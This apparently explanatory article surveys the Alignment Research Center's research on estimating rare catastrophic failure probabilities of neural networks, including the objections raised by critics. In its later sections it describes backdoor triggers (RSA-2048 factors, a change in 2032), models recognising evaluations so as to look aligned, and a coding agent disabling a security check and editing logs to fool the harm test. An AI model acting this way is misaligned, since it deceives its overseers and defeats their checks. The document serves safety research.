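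The center found mechanistic estimators with finite cumulative error for three kinds of problem: the share of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula, the product of random tensors (arrays with several indices) summed over their shared indices, and the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations. The covariance estimator works even in the worst case.

An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample in a collaboration between the two organisations, and the center checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The counterexample concerns a function built from B layers of random lookup tables, each of which maps B possible states to B possible states. An input starts in some state, follows one table in each layer, and produces an output of +1 or −1. The early layers have an enormous number of tables, and the number falls by a factor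 of B⁴ from each layer to the next until a single table remains.

Following an input through B layers one at a time takes B steps. The algorithm shortens this by computing many short paths in parallel, one starting at each layer. When the input's path reaches the same state as one of these stored paths, the two coincide from then on, so the algorithm can jump to the end of the stored path. Such meetings happen quickly, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. A special encoding lets the algorithm look up one entry in every layer at once with little computation. As a result, a run needs only about B^(4/5) of these combined lookups. With a million layers, that is about 65,000 lookups, a factor of 16 fewer than the steps needed to go layer by layer.

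A rough count shows why this defeats the conjecture. A layer with G tables has GB random entries, which contribute a variance of about 1/(GB) to the average output. An estimator can't remove that variance until it has looked up a good part of those entries, which takes about GB lookups. The variance times the number of lookups needed is therefore about 1 for every layer, whatever the value of G. Together the B layers add about B to the cumulative error, but a bound proportional to the compute used by one run would allow only about B^(4/5), and the gap between the two grows without limit as B increases.

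The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture in which algorithms can learn about the function only through lookups. Hilton and colleagues think the main conjecture is very likely false too, although disproving it may require an assumption from cryptography or complexity theory. The counterexample doesn't affect the matching sampling principle.

The center wanted the speedup mainly as a proxy for "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. If a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling, researchers could have searched for estimators with finite cumulative error, a precise target that AI systems can work towards. The proxy was always imperfect, because quasi-Monte Carlo often has finite cumulative error but isn't mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues now consider the project, which took about a person-year, a strategic mistake because AI systems had a good chance of soon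 solving such a formal problem anyway.

The lost speedup would have made little difference for rare failures. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, it would have divided naive sampling's 10⁸ runs by about 18, the natural logarithm of 10⁸, leaving more than 5 million. Splitting needs far fewer runs in the ideal case.

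## Do results for random networks extend to trained ones?

The theorems and contest results that favour calculation from the weights all concern networks with random weights. Deployed networks are trained, and training undermines the assumptions that make the calculation accurate.

### What training changes

In a random network, cumulant propagation can drop the higher cumulants because each neuron sums many weakly related contributions, which keeps its input close to Gaussian. Training adjusts every weight in response to the same errors, so the weights come to depend on one another, and contributions that used to cancel can reinforce one another.

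A small calculation shows how much this can matter for rare failures. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal numbers and the network fails when its score exceeds 6. Here are three possible scores:

| Score | First three cumulants | Fourth cumulant | Failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single input | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Products of 128 separate pairs of inputs, summed and divided by √128 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
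| The product of two inputs | 0, 1, 0 | 6 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

An algorithm that calculates the first three cumulants perfectly and ignores the rest returns 10⁻⁹ every time. That estimate is six times too low for the sum of 128 products, which depends a little on each of 256 inputs as a random network would, and nearly 400,000 times too low for the single product. Adding the fourth cumulant raises the estimate for the single product only to 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is still more than 1,000 times too low. Training could easily produce a score like the single product, for example if the task depends on whether two particular features occur together.

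### Evidence from trained networks

*Competing with sampling* describes the Alignment Research Center's first serious attempt to handle a trained network. The network has one very wide hidden layer and a single output. Its first-layer weights stay random, and gradient descent trains only the second layer to match some target function. The estimator receives the weights and some advice, and has to perform as well as sampling whatever the second-layer weights are. A separate algorithm must produce the advice from the full record of the training run, in time proportional to the record's length.

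The center doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because some choices of second-layer weights make the high-order cumulants the largest. Its alternative is to write the score as a polynomial in the inputs, store the coefficients of each degree in an array, and calculate the score's cumulants by multiplying copies of these arrays together. The simplest case is a score of the form Σ Sᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, where S is a symmetric matrix with zeros on its diagonal. The rth cumulant (for r of at least 2) is then

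κᵣ = 2^(r−1) (r − 1)! tr(Sʳ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the product of two inputs, S has ½ in two places and zeros elsewhere. The traces of S², S³ and S⁴ are ½, 0 and ⅛, so the cumulants are 1, 0 and 6, as in the table. One small matrix gives every cumulant, and together they determine the whole distribution, including its tail.

Scores of higher degree are much harder, because there are infinitely many ways to join the arrays and the estimator must identify which ones matter. The arrays can come from the advice, which has room for them as long as the hidden layer is wider than the number of runs the estimator is compared with. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, the sum can be computed by brute force. For layers that are wide but not enormously so, the center reported substantial but partial progress. It also suspected that the finished algorithm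 might be slower than sampling in practice, and called the setting "fairly narrow".

The other evidence is an experiment in distillation, which trains a small student network to imitate a teacher network. Ordinary distillation runs both networks on sampled inputs and adjusts the student to reduce the difference between their outputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues instead used cumulant propagation to estimate the average loss from the two networks' weights, and applied gradient descent to that estimate. The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. This "mechanistic distillation" worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary distillation with a similar number of FLOPs per step.

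Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest that the method may have performed worse because its guarantees cover random networks and the student was partly trained. But the networks were also very narrow, and the error bound they conjecture is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. For K = 3, this factor is 1/8 at width 8 and about 1/260,000 at width 256. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of training from the effect of width. It also measured an average loss, not the probability of a rare event.

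Even tiny trained networks are difficult to explain. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Paul Christiano, who announced his return as ARC's executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026), wrote in a reply to a reader that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

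### Splitting the weights into structure and randomness

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues propose treating a trained network's weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, and a part that is still effectively random. They take the idea from the mathematician Terence Tao, who used the same division to study prime numbers.

An example shows what the estimator would gain from advice. Suppose the network computes a standard normal feature t, and training has made it add 8 to the score whenever t exceeds 5. The rest of the network is still random and contributes an independent standard normal z to the score. Failure again means a score above 6. If the estimator treats the whole network as random, it returns 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, because such a rare jump barely changes the first three cumulants. If the estimator is given this feature as advice, it can handle the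 cases where t is above 5 and at most 5 separately. When t exceeds 5, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the network fails if z is above −2, which happens 98% of the time. The estimator can therefore calculate, without observing a failure, that the total failure probability is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 300 times the original estimate.

The hard part is finding t. Mike Winer (2026), a researcher at the center, gives his own view of the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*:

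1. Monitor training, and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert the structure into advice for the estimator.
3. Use the estimator and a description of the input distribution to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

Winer's reason for watching the training run comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no efficient analysis of the finished weights could work. But the structure would have had to enter the weights during training, and an algorithm that recorded each step might detect it then.

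The right form for the advice is much less clear. Winer's best guess is some kind of compression, and his example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely describe the trained network. That description is short but extremely slow to use, because it requires repeating the training. So the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

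The Alignment Research Center doubts that its earlier idea works as stated. The idea was to find a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. But a network might first apply a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, to its own weights. The estimator would then need a compressed description of the function's output, which a description of the weights might not provide.

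If finding the advice takes as much compute as the training, the total compute doubles, which the center considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. But a tester who receives only the finished weights can't use the method. The estimator also can't always check the advice. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one that happens to fail unusually often. An algorithm with access to the process can report this, but there may be no short proof of it, so the estimator has to use the report without verifying it. An outside auditor would therefore depend on the developer to keep an honest record.

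Winer calls many of these thoughts "half-baked" because the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and he says continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. Christiano divides the plan into two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete.

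### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the center, wrote the most detailed criticism in a sequence of posts called *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025). The center recommends them to readers who want to understand the objections.

One objection is that the failure probability depends partly on facts about the world that no analysis of the network can supply. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the failure probability is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on how people write, and the weights may contain no information about that.

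The center replies that an estimator needs only the information the model has. It has to account for a link between unkindness and untruth only if the weights encode one. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for a model that plans to misbehave, since the plan would depend on the model's own expectations. But he points out that this standard means giving up on predicting ordinary accidents, because a model usually has no information about how often people will trigger them by chance. He also says that after a year at the center he still couldn't explain the meaning of "what the model knows."

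Winer gives a fuller reply. He proposes learning the input distribution from data and restricting calculation to the network. He argues that training has optimised the network's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised the world in that way (unless someone has poisoned the data). In his simplest example, the inputs follow a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. The tester estimates the mean from samples, then calculates the network's average output.

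This can help a lot with rare failures. Suppose the variance is 1 and failure means an input above 4. With 10,000 samples, the tester knows the mean to within about 0.01, which gives a relative error of 4% in a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Naive sampling would need about 18 million samples to match that. But nearly all the gain comes from assuming a normal distribution, the same kind of assumption that produced severe underestimates on the hexadecimal strings. Winer says the center has spent very little time on real data so far.

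Matolcsi's biggest worry is that estimating rare failure probabilities in trained networks may be impossible. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". A response can reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the total also depends on what it finds there.

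Matolcsi is more hopeful about using the estimates only as a training signal, to lower the estimated probability on every distribution that an adversary can construct. Such estimates need not be accurate in absolute terms, but he warns that training may exploit their errors. For example, suppose 1,000 candidate networks all have a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the lowest of the 1,000 estimates will be around 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A developer who picks that network will think it is far safer than the others, although it is equally dangerous. Gradient descent selects for low estimates much more strongly than a choice among 1,000 networks does.

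Some triggers also have almost no probability under any distribution a tester could write down. Matolcsi repeats an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. If a tester fills prompts with random primes of the right length, each has about a 10⁻³⁰⁵ chance of being one of the factors. Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would be too small to influence training. According to Matolcsi, the center acknowledges the problem but has no proposed solution.

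The center's other line of research, mechanistic anomaly detection, might help by flagging when a model produces a good-looking output for an unusual reason. Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold.

### Which prior suits a prompt?

Gaussian-process methods face a similar gap between random and trained networks. For random networks, the covariance function can be derived from theory, and in Phase 1 of the estimation contest it predicted the error of a cubature rule almost exactly. But that function describes the typical network before training. Training is meant to make a language model unlike a typical random network, and the model takes text as input.

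The simplest covariance function for text compares prompts token by token. Let two prompts have covariance ρᵐ, where m is the number of positions at which their tokens differ. If the input distribution draws each token independently, as in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the vector z that Bayesian quadrature needs has a closed form:

z(x) = ∏ᵢ [ρ + (1 − ρ)pᵢ(xᵢ)],

where pᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability of token xᵢ at position i. A sum over more than 10¹⁴⁰ strings becomes a product of thirty factors.

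Under this prior, however, the runs reveal almost nothing about individual prompts. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 48,262. Two random prompts of thirty tokens will almost never share a token at any position, so their covariance is 0.9³⁰, or 0.042. After 65,000 runs, the standard deviation for a new prompt's score falls only from 1 to 0.98. The runs determine the average score accurately, but the estimated failure probability still comes almost entirely from the tail of the prior.

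An embedding, which is a list of numbers produced by a language model that places texts with similar meanings close together, could provide a better measure of similarity. The surrogate could then use results from a prompt's paraphrases to predict its score. But the trained network may respond very differently to two similar prompts. Suppose two prompts differ only in giving the year as 2031 or 2032, and their embeddings are a tenth of a length scale apart. With a Gaussian covariance function and a prior standard deviation of 1, a score of 0 on the first prompt leaves a standard deviation of 0.1 on the second. If the failure threshold is 4, the second prompt would have to be 40 standard deviations from its predicted score to fail. A model that changes its behaviour in 2032, as in Hilton's example, would fail on the second prompt despite this prediction. A much shorter length scale would allow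 for the change, but each run would then again provide little information about any other prompt.

The tester could also build the covariance function from the network under test, since its activations show which distinctions between prompts it makes. One option is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how infinitely wide networks change during training. It compares two inputs using the gradients of the score with respect to the weights. But computing a gradient requires running the network on the input, which already gives the score. The last activations have the same drawback when failure depends only on the next token, because they determine all the logits.

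These objections are weaker when failure depends on a long response. If the prompt has 30 tokens and the response has 1,000, reading the prompt takes about 3% of the compute of a full run. A surrogate built on the activations at the end of the prompt can therefore screen about 34 prompts with the compute of one full run. If the surrogate instead uses a separate embedding model with 100 million parameters, and the network has 8 billion, it can screen about 2,700. This saving is useful, but random screening still could not estimate failure probabilities of 10⁻⁹, so the tester would have to combine the surrogate with splitting, as in Bayesian subset simulation.

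### The input distribution and the test for harm

Every method here needs a formal input distribution. A tester could use a language model that imitates users' prompts, since such a model can generate new prompts and assign a probability to each. The estimate then depends on how well the model imitates rare prompts. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up one in 100,000 real prompts but one in 10 million generated ones, the estimated rate of failures it causes will be 100 times too low, even if the estimate is exact for the generated prompts.

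Generated prompts can also differ from real ones in ways that a capable model might detect. Christiano writes that AI systems are already fully aware when they are being evaluated, and that one that wanted wide deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned. If such a model can recognise every prompt in the test distribution as synthetic, its true failure probability on that distribution may be zero. A calculation from the weights would give that probability correctly, but the tester needs the failure probability in deployment.

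Every method also needs an automatic test that decides whether an output is harmful. This is trivial for a single unwanted token. For sabotage or deception, the center suggests combining many copies of a language model into a system that investigates each output carefully. The test's false alarms must be rarer than the failures. If the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and the test wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, a perfect estimator returns about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, 99% of it from false alarms. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million harmless outputs without a false alarm, by the 3/N bound.

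Missed harms are more dangerous, particularly if developers train the model to lower the estimate. Suppose a model causes harm on one input in a million and the test detects half of these cases. Training that removes every detected case leaves a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and an estimate of zero. A capable model could also learn to turn detected harms into missed ones. For example, a coding agent that disables a security check might also edit the log that the test reads, so that the test passes it despite the same harm. The center acknowledges that a model smarter than the test could find ways to fool it.

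Christiano suggests using the estimator to predict the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should rise when the model starts trying to take control, even if nobody carries out the investigation. He notes that this fails if the model would succeed so completely that investigators would find nothing. One could instead predict what they would find if they shut down every AI system at the most revealing moment, but he considers that "still far from bulletproof". Winer describes the same difficulty as distinguishing a good world from one that only looks good, perhaps because someone has tampered with the cameras. He calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the center's agenda.
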